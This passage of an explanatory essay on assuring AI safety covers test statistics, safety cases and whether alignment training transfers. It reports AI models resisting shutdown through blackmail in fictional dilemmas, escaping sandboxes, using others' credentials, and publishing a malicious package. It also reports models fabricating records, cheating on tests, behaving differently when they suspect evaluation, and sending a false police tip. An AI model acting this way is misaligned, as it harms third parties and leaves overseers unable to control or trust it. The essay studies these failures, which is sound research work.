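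The last row involves checking the engineers' model as well as passing a test. Suppose the model predicts that a bracket will shake most at 180 vibrations a second, but on the test bench it shakes most at 140. The bracket may survive, but the mismatch shows that the model is missing something, so the engineers should not trust it about conditions they cannot reproduce. Byrnes's colleagues could not rehearse a flight through the corona, so they relied on a model they had checked against tests on Earth. Their component on NASA's Parker Solar Probe worked perfectly in the corona the first time.

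For the company, the first row is already a problem. Byrnes points out that when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented one yet. A specification detailed enough to check the agent's daily decisions would have to contain the ideas that the owner wants the agent to come up with.

Byrnes still considers engineering rigour the right standard for such an agent. He regards the four practices as the bare minimum for getting anything to work the first time in a very new situation, and he expects highly capable AI to face one. At some point AI systems will get their first real opportunity to entrench their own power irreversibly, and there will be no second attempt. He suggests that the specification would have to describe the agent's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, but he says he does not know how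 to write such a specification. In reply to Achiam's complaint, he says that if AI lacks the practices of other engineering fields, the companies racing to build it, OpenAI included, are more to blame than the people who worry about extinction.

A specification of an agent's motivation might say, for example, that the agent never deceives its owner about the company's finances. The environment would be the range of temptations the agent could meet, including one where a lie would save the company and nobody could find out. The model would be a theory that predicts how often the agent would lie in each case, based on how the developer trained it. Tests would compare those predictions with what the agent does. Developers can already run such tests, but how well the measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations is still a central research question, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

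### A list of forbidden actions

Byrnes argues that nobody would know how to apply the four practices even if the owner specified only what the agent must not do, such as break the law, and left it otherwise free to invent. Byrnes also argues that a longer list of prohibitions would not help. A smart agent that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes. If the agent obeys the spirit, the list could have a single rule, "Don't do bad things", and Byrnes sees no reason why three hundred pages would be easier to enforce than that one rule.

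He is right about the loopholes but overstates the rest of the argument. Even an agent that wants to do what people intend has to find out what that is, and people often disagree or have never said. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. It seems to have misread the instruction, and a written rule about alerts could have prevented the mistake. OpenAI sets out principles for its models in the Model Spec and tests whether they follow it. Its reasoning models also resisted attacks best when the rule was clear.

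So Achiam's specification would help an agent that already tries to comply, and it would give evaluators something definite to test, but it would not show that the agent tries to comply. Someone also has to think of each rule in advance, and few people would have thought to specify whether a monitoring notification counts as a Slack message.

### Testing a little more each time

Byrnes also considers the objection that AI will improve gradually. If developers can run unlimited low-stakes tests of each slightly better system, they can find and fix its faults, as engineers do with products whose failures do little harm. On this view, they don't need a deep theory because each step stays close to conditions they have already tested.

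Byrnes replies that the steps lead to millions of AI systems that are much faster than people, keep learning for what amounts to centuries of experience, invent new technologies, and could reorganise the world if they chose to. He argues that no safe test environment resembles that situation, however gradually it arrives. He compares the plan to a worry that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. It does not help to set off a bomb a tenth of the size, see that the atmosphere has not ignited, and then try one twice as big.

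The comparison works for dangers that have a threshold, where every test below the threshold passes and the first failure is the catastrophe. Even then, a physicist with a theory of how heat spreads through air could use measurements from small explosions to estimate how close the next bomb would come to the threshold. Gradual progress therefore gives developers more data to compare with a theory, but they still need to develop the theory.

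Unlike igniting the atmosphere, though, many AI failures show up early in milder forms. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and built tests from them. It found that improving on those tests made the model behave more safely once it was back in real use. This is the sort of learning that Rohin Shah and the other optimists expected. It required incidents that did limited damage and that someone noticed, so the objection is stronger for ordinary misbehaviour than for an agent's first chance to do something irreversible.

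### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent tasks without a catastrophe, and each task has the same unknown chance p of causing one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.3%. The true rate might be far lower, but the record alone cannot show it.

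Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its maker would need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven roughly that far without a human driver by mid-2026. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

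Suppose the acceptable chance that an agent causes a catastrophe is one in a billion per task. To show this by testing, the developer needs three billion tasks without a catastrophe, which would take over eight years at a million a day. Even this target may be too lax, because an agent given ten billion tasks a year would cause about ten catastrophes a year at that rate.

Software has an advantage over cars here, since a developer can run many copies at once. At 100 million tasks a day, three billion would take a month. But the tasks have to be independent. Running the same thousand scenarios three million times each would provide a lot of evidence about those scenarios but little about any others. The tasks also have to resemble real use closely enough that the agent could cause the catastrophe, or a safe imitation of it, and that someone would notice.

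Updates weaken the inference further, because the bound applies to the version that the developer tested. If an agent does a million tasks a day and its developer replaces the model every three months, each version accumulates about 90 million tasks. A clean record then gives a bound of about one in 30 million per task, more than thirty times too high. The developer could combine the records of successive versions, but only by assuming that no update made catastrophe more likely, which is part of what the record was meant to show. OpenAI warns that evidence that supports confidence in one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

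Changing use has a similar effect. If a share s of the tasks is of a new kind, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × p_old + s × p_new,

and a record made up of old tasks says nothing about p_new. Suppose 1% of tasks are new. To keep their contribution alone below one in a billion, p_new must be below one in ten million, which requires 30 million clean tasks of the new kind. The owner of an inventive company would want the agent to start doing such tasks long before anyone had tested it on 30 million of them.

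The same arithmetic applies to Critch's figure of 99.99994% confidence in each of a million operations, which gives only 55% confidence in all of them. The corresponding failure rate is about 6 in 10 million. Establishing that rate through tests with no failures would take about five million trials, five times the number of operations in the calculation.

By themselves, the thousand safe operations in Critch's question are weak evidence that the next million will be safe. Someone who initially considers every failure rate equally likely should, after n successes, give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m operations also succeed. With n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, this is 0.1%. Few people know so little about a system they have built, and an engineer who understands why a device works can reasonably start with much more confidence in it. As Byrnes argues, that extra confidence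 comes from the understanding, and only a little of it comes from the thousand trials.

Some harms, such as the pollution and resource exhaustion that Critch mentions, also add up without any single failure. If society could tolerate 100 units of such damage, a million operations could each cause no more than 0.0001 units on average. Testing one operation at a time would probably pass all of them, including those that did ten times that much damage.

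### How far a large test can see

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for predicting how a new model will behave in real use. The researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last answer, and have the new model write one instead. A grading model then counts various kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same count on real traffic to check their forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

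Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that their method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts based on a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused trouble were right seven times. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

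Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to imperfections in the replay, which better engineering may remove. The limit on rare events is harder to overcome. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, and a one-in-a-billion event is 5,000 times rarer than that. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The replayed conversations also come from people using the older model, who may ask for quite different things once a more capable one is available.

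Aircraft makers face the same problem with rare events. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a safety threshold for aircraft of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Engineers can instead test the parts and reason about how they combine. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, any one of which can fly it, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion, and a few thousand failure-free hours per computer are enough to support the estimate.

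A reader of Byrnes's argument proposed a similar approach for AI: aiming for very high reliability in narrow pieces, such as a single model response that withstands certain hacks 99.99% of the time. He wrote that this would not solve every problem of a large system, just as vehicle engineering does not solve every problem with vehicles, but that it could be a big part of the solution. Byrnes did not object to better parts, but he doubted that their test results would still hold when the agent does things nobody has thought of, unless developers understand the parts well enough to extrapolate.

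The reliability of a system built from reliable parts depends on whether those parts fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion, but if the failures always coincide, all ten fail in 10% of cases. Even a much weaker correlation greatly increases the risk. If just one case in 1,000 defeats every safeguard, the total risk is at least one in 1,000, however well the safeguards perform in other cases.

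Dung and Mai assessed seven approaches to alignment against seven conditions under which such approaches might fail. One condition is an extreme or sudden jump in capabilities, since a method may work only up to some level of capability. They tentatively concluded that the approaches share many of their weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how strongly the failures coincide, but it suggests that a developer should sometimes prefer a mediocre safeguard that fails under unusual conditions to a better one that fails when the others do.

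### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones until each rests on something that a reviewer can examine. For a robotaxi, the overall claim might be that a particular software version is acceptably safe on the surface streets of Phoenix in dry weather. The smaller claims would be that the car recognises pedestrians, that it stops safely when a sensor fails, and that the company can keep it out of storms. Mileage, simulations and inspections would each support one of these. A company that writes a safety case has to explain how its evidence leads to its conclusion, which it would not have to do if it only presented good test results.

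The writer of a safety case needs an exact description of the system and its use, a limit on acceptable risk, and a reason to believe each claim. Reviewers need enough access to look for claims that the writer has left out. A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If it depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, it has only a 77% chance of being sound.

For a general agent, the easiest safety argument to support is that it cannot cause a catastrophe. A developer can test whether the agent can carry out a serious attack, for example, and if it fails even with help, its motives matter much less. This argument fails once an agent is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the developer then has to argue that the agent won't do so or that other safeguards would stop it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers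 this a much harder scientific problem, because capability tests measure what a model can do, whereas alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of roughly this kind. Anthropic has issued a risk report that describes the misbehaviour it has seen in a model and the safeguards in place, and rates the overall risk as "very low". Anthropic acknowledges that the model had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but argues that this does not imply a significantly higher risk of serious harm. Because the argument is written down, critics can challenge that step directly. OpenAI gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and plans to make the resulting evidence central to its safety cases. These agents have found models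 that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that made up replacement records without telling the user.

Such a search can find rare failures much faster than random testing, but the 3/n bound does not apply to it because the auditors do not sample tasks as they occur in use. If the auditors find nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how well they find deliberately planted faults.

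The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that assurance should depend less on tests before release. It favours release in stages, live monitoring, and permission that developers must renew. This approach would suit a safety case that has to change with every update, and it resembles how California treated Waymo's cars on freeways. The approach assumes that any trouble at one stage will be survivable, and visible before the next begins.

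### What a proof needs

A mathematical proof could in principle avoid the need for billions of trials. He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee for cars, robots and other machines controlled by AI. A deterministic guarantee states that the system is safe in every scenario x in a set X. A probabilistic one states that

E[f(x)] < θ,

where scenarios follow a distribution P, f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not, and θ is the largest failure rate that people will accept. The deterministic version needs a full description of the possible scenarios and a precise definition of "safe". The probabilistic version tolerates some failures, but it also needs P and θ. Both need an accurate model of the system and its surroundings.

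Deterministic proofs have worked for simple systems in simple environments, but He and colleagues know of no driverless car that anyone has proved free of crashes in real traffic. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and the neural networks that control such cars are very hard to analyse. Testing in simulation is more practical but can badly underestimate the risk, because the simulated world differs from the real one. They therefore recommend proving a bound on the failure rate and tightening it over time. Their 2025 paper is a research plan for doing this and identifies the remaining problems.

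The plan is harder to carry out for an agent that runs a company. A car does not change the weather, so its maker can estimate how often it rains from existing records. Other drivers could be modelled similarly, from records of ordinary driving. Where people's behaviour depends strongly on the system, as it can when they interact with it directly, He and colleagues suggest assuming that those people are trying to cause a failure, within limits set by law and knowledge of the field. Nearly everything that matters to the company agent reacts to it, including customers, rivals, regulators and other AI systems, and many of the limits are unknown. The agent also helps to determine P, because its choices affect which situations it meets next.

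Defining failure is an even bigger problem. A collision is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for "the agent has harmed society", and better tools for writing and checking proofs would not supply one. Dung and Mai note that a proof may use a definition of safety so narrow that it allows some catastrophes, and that companies may not adopt a provably safe system if it performs worse than competing systems.

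Narrower guarantees are still useful. A bank could prove that its payment software never transfers more than $10,000 without a second person's approval. The proof would concern a small program, not the agent that uses it, so it would remain valid however capable the agent became. It would limit the agent's transfers only if the agent had no other way to move money, and it would not show that the second person understood what they were approving.

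No such guarantee exists for the general agent as a whole. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in December 2026, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. A few days earlier, according to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders had told the British prime minister that researchers lack reliable evidence that existing safety mechanisms would keep more powerful systems under control.

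### When the agent suspects a test

The 3/n bound assumes that a test is a fair sample of what the system does in use. A brake pad behaves the same on a test bench as on a road if the heat and pressure match, but an agent may also react to being tested. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a system that can tell when it is being tested, and is capable of deception, could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release.

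A test record can be misleading if an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it believes it is in a test and in 2% when it believes the situation is real. If it suspects a test in 95% of test cases, and wrongly in 5% of real ones, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.2%, while the rate in use is about 1.9%. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.9%. If the agent behaves worse when it suspects a test, the tests will overestimate the rate in use. If it behaves the same in both cases, its awareness of tests does not bias the estimate.

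Models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's testers at AISI, reports one of the highest rates. In a test before release, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese account of the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

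Given the 96% figure, evaluators cannot assume that the model believed the test was real, so they need separate evidence about how much its suspicion affected what it did. The figure does not show that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it would have behaved worse if it had not wondered. It comes from one test of one pre-release version, and a test with obvious signs of artificiality would raise the rate for any attentive model. To learn whether the model can tell tests from ordinary use, evaluators would also need to know how often it has such thoughts in ordinary use.

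In the online essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses audits that Anthropic has published, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, the investigators linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The rates for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

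It is not obvious whether a model will behave better in tests or in real use. OpenAI studied models that reason a lot about how someone might be grading or overseeing them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better in a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them even though its absolute rates were inaccurate.

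A model that wrongly suspects its situation is simulated can be dangerous. In July 2026, during a security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nothing was real.

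Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations predict good behaviour in such tests, so more good results of the same kind could not settle the disagreement.

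Evaluators also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does not always do so. Forkast reported that in tests by Apollo Research, a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 43% of samples, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16%. The drop could mean either that the newer model suspected less or that it said less. There is some reason to expect the underlying tendency to grow, because OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of some training aimed purely at capabilities.

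One remedy is to make tests more like real use, for example by replaying real conversations. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked which conversations came from tests, it picked out almost 100% of traditional tests, 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. It apparently could not tell replays from real conversations. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because they use tools, and a simulated tool may return something inconsistent. OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools, using the original files and records of earlier tool responses. Another model did hardly better than chance at telling these simulated sessions from real ones. A more capable agent may notice flaws that this judge missed, in which case the developer has to improve the simulation with each generation.

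Evaluators can also try to measure or suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested directly in its internal activity. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings, partly so that they can steer this activity during a test and see how the model then behaves. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, the results would be much more credible. The developer would still have to show that the steering had changed the suspicion and not something else that affects behaviour.

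Neither remedy works well for the situations that worry Byrnes most. Replay needs past conversations, and nobody has a record of an agent's first real opportunity to take power. A test would have to invent that opportunity, and an attentive agent would have good reason to doubt that it was real. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It also reports that such thoughts rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with high autonomy. Such an agent might also suspect that a real opportunity was a test, so its developer would need to know how it behaves when it wrongly believes that nothing is at stake.

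## Does the alignment training of today's agents hold in new situations and newer models?

Developers of commercial language-model agents train them on a limited set of situations and sell them for use in others, and every few months they apply their methods to a more capable model. Both practices depend on transfer, so these agents are the closest available test of whether alignment training would carry over to highly capable AI. Anthropic has published detailed results for its Claude models, including some unfavorable ones.

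### How developers train an agent to behave

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, including many science fiction stories about computers that kill people. Developers then train it to behave in a particular way by giving it examples of good responses to imitate and rewarding it for responses that people prefer, often using a second model to predict those preferences. Some developers also write down principles. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of this kind, which it calls a constitution.

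In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software and receives a reward when it succeeds. This makes it more skilful, but if an automatic check has a flaw, the model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Training that worked for chat but not for agents

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this and what it learnt about which kinds of training carry over.

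Most of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for an agent that could read a company's email and send messages. In training, behaving well had mostly meant behaving well in a chat, just as reaching the coin in CoinRun's training levels had meant reaching the right-hand wall.

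Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the alignment training did not cover, the model relied on what it had learnt from the documents it was first trained on. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories often do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

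### Refusing, explaining and advising

The researchers gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training. They measured the results with three "honeypots", tests that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Sonnet 4's original training took place before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the training documents could not have described that test.

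The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three honeypots. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of Claude resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
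| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

It is surprising that the first set of examples had so little effect, since every one showed Claude resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Often, though, the model had just ignored the temptation. To get better examples, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learnt to reason that way without them.

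In the advice examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and Claude gives the user thoughtful advice. These examples are much less like the honeypots, in which the model itself has to act, yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on honeypots.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. An example in which Claude ignores a chance to blackmail an engineer is consistent with many rules, from "never coerce anyone" to "disregard gossip in emails". An example in which Claude explains to a user why coercion is wrong is consistent with far fewer. The quality of the explanation also mattered. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. When the researchers skipped this step,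 the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

They then ran a broader audit, in which an AI tested the models in many other situations. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its products. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

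Training on cases like the test can therefore hide a fault from the test without fixing it, leaving the developer worse informed than before. If a developer wants methods that transfer, it is more useful to keep some tests very different from anything in the training data and see whether results on those tests improve.

### Stories, documents and unused tools

The researchers also tried to change what the model expects AI systems to be like. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

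The researchers also tried a simpler change. They took existing training conversations, most of which contained a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model still improved faster on the honeypots than it did with the plain conversations. As with the moved coins in CoinRun, the researchers knew which feature to vary, here because they had learned it from the blackmail results.

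Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another method that follows the same approach. It first teaches a model the content of its written specification, which improves how the model generalises from later alignment training.

These results are fairly strong evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations. They also show that it can easily fail to do so, since data sets that looked similar gave results ranging from 15% to 1%. Even after training on the constitution, one of the better methods, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the intended character.

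### Four incidents in later models

By May 2026, Anthropic had used these techniques in every model released since Opus 4.5. Later models still did serious harm in situations nobody had tested. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

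In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

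Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

Another incident shows that a model can know a principle without applying it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of its reasoning passages. Yet when researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no permission.

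Replays also showed which information would have changed Opus 4.7's behaviour. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record that showed the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), since the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that forbade access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. Good behaviour therefore depended on someone raising the question of permission, and an agent in a new line of business will often have to raise it unprompted.

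Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed faults this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. Waymo's fix for roadworks had a similar gap.

### Did newer models improve?

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested eight models in them. In one set, the model had to retrieve a secret in a security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. In the other, it had an ordinary programming or data task that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

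| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts generally became rarer in newer models, but the security exercise shows no such trend. There, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the three oldest models. An AI auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour as each run unfolded, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. Anthropic also warns against giving much weight to the models' exact order.

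Improvement also depended on the situation. When researchers replayed a decisive moment from one of the real incidents, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, but the newer Opus 5 almost never did. When they replayed one from the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 held back every time.

Two months later, Anthropic tested newer models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks had no solution. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. With this many scenarios, the fall from 39% is too large to be chance, though the 0.2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could easily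 be.

Mythos 5.1 had not tried to leave its sandbox in the September test. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. But a developer who had run only the first test would have concluded that Mythos 5.1 no longer had the problem. An outside tester had also seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

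Greater capability did not bring the misbehaviour back. In the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi uses Anthropic's capability index to estimate that Mythos 5.2 is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. Use of outside credentials and files fell almost sevenfold between the two models. This is encouraging for the hope that developers can keep up with stronger models, but other traits got worse. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. thezvi also noticed that Mythos 5.2's harmlessness scores had slipped somewhat, though not by a worrying amount.

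### New lessons or a known test?

The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that general alignment training now carries over better to situations like these. It could also mean that Anthropic trained specifically against a failure it had discovered, or that the newer models behaved well because the situation looked like a test.

Some direct evidence suggests that alignment training generalises better in newer models. Anthropic built twelve scenarios that tend to produce biased reasoning and scored eleven models from 1 (best) to 10. Several older models averaged between 5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, although Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning while training them. Progress was uneven, since Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had averaged 2.4. In a separate experiment, adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced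 biased reasoning in a test that was not part of the training.

The November result is harder to interpret because, by then, Anthropic had made the simulated incidents a standard part of its pre-release tests and had been removing training tasks that rewarded misbehaviour. A developer who can see such scores will keep changing the training until the scores improve. The result still suggests that developers can repair a known fault in a stronger model. But it is little evidence of whether Mythos 5's training would have worked on Mythos 5.2, and the next unexpected situation may expose a different fault.

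A model's suspicion that a scenario is fake can raise or lower its scores. In the simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it believed all or part of the scenario was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it thought the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm when they reached it.

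In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the AI researcher peralice (2026) gives evidence that suspicion can also improve a model's behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to take a shortcut, but in 7% when a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

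The experiment took a couple of days and used one sentence in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that the model recognises as a test of conduct could underestimate how much it cheats by a factor of about five. The result would also show that a principle in Claude's constitution, quoted by cheema, does not fully carry over. The principle is that the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it.

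On a wider set of such tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on a public programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed to tempt models. peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often. So at least part of the improvement may be limited to situations that look like honeypots. It is unclear how much of the fall in the sandbox test has the same cause, though Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

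### Claude on real websites

Real use avoids some problems of simulation, because the consequences are real whatever the model believes. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites during tests and internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models submitting real forms, exploiting a flaw in a university's server and obtaining public data without paying the usual fee. Several of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

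Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company considers the harm minimal and the cases much less serious than the security incidents. The cases are still useful evidence about whether alignment training transfers to new situations, because the tasks were often mundane, and a low rate of blackmail in dramatic dilemmas does not show that an agent will stop when a form fails to load.

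While carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. A person would probably have known not to send made-up content to a police tip line, even without a rule against it.

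The police system marked the tip as spam, so little harm resulted. But the model sent it on 18 July and Anthropic did not find it until 28 September. Shah expects developers to learn from small failures, but they can do so only if they notice them. Anthropic's immediate response, like most of Waymo's, was a restriction. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### When training rewards the wrong lesson

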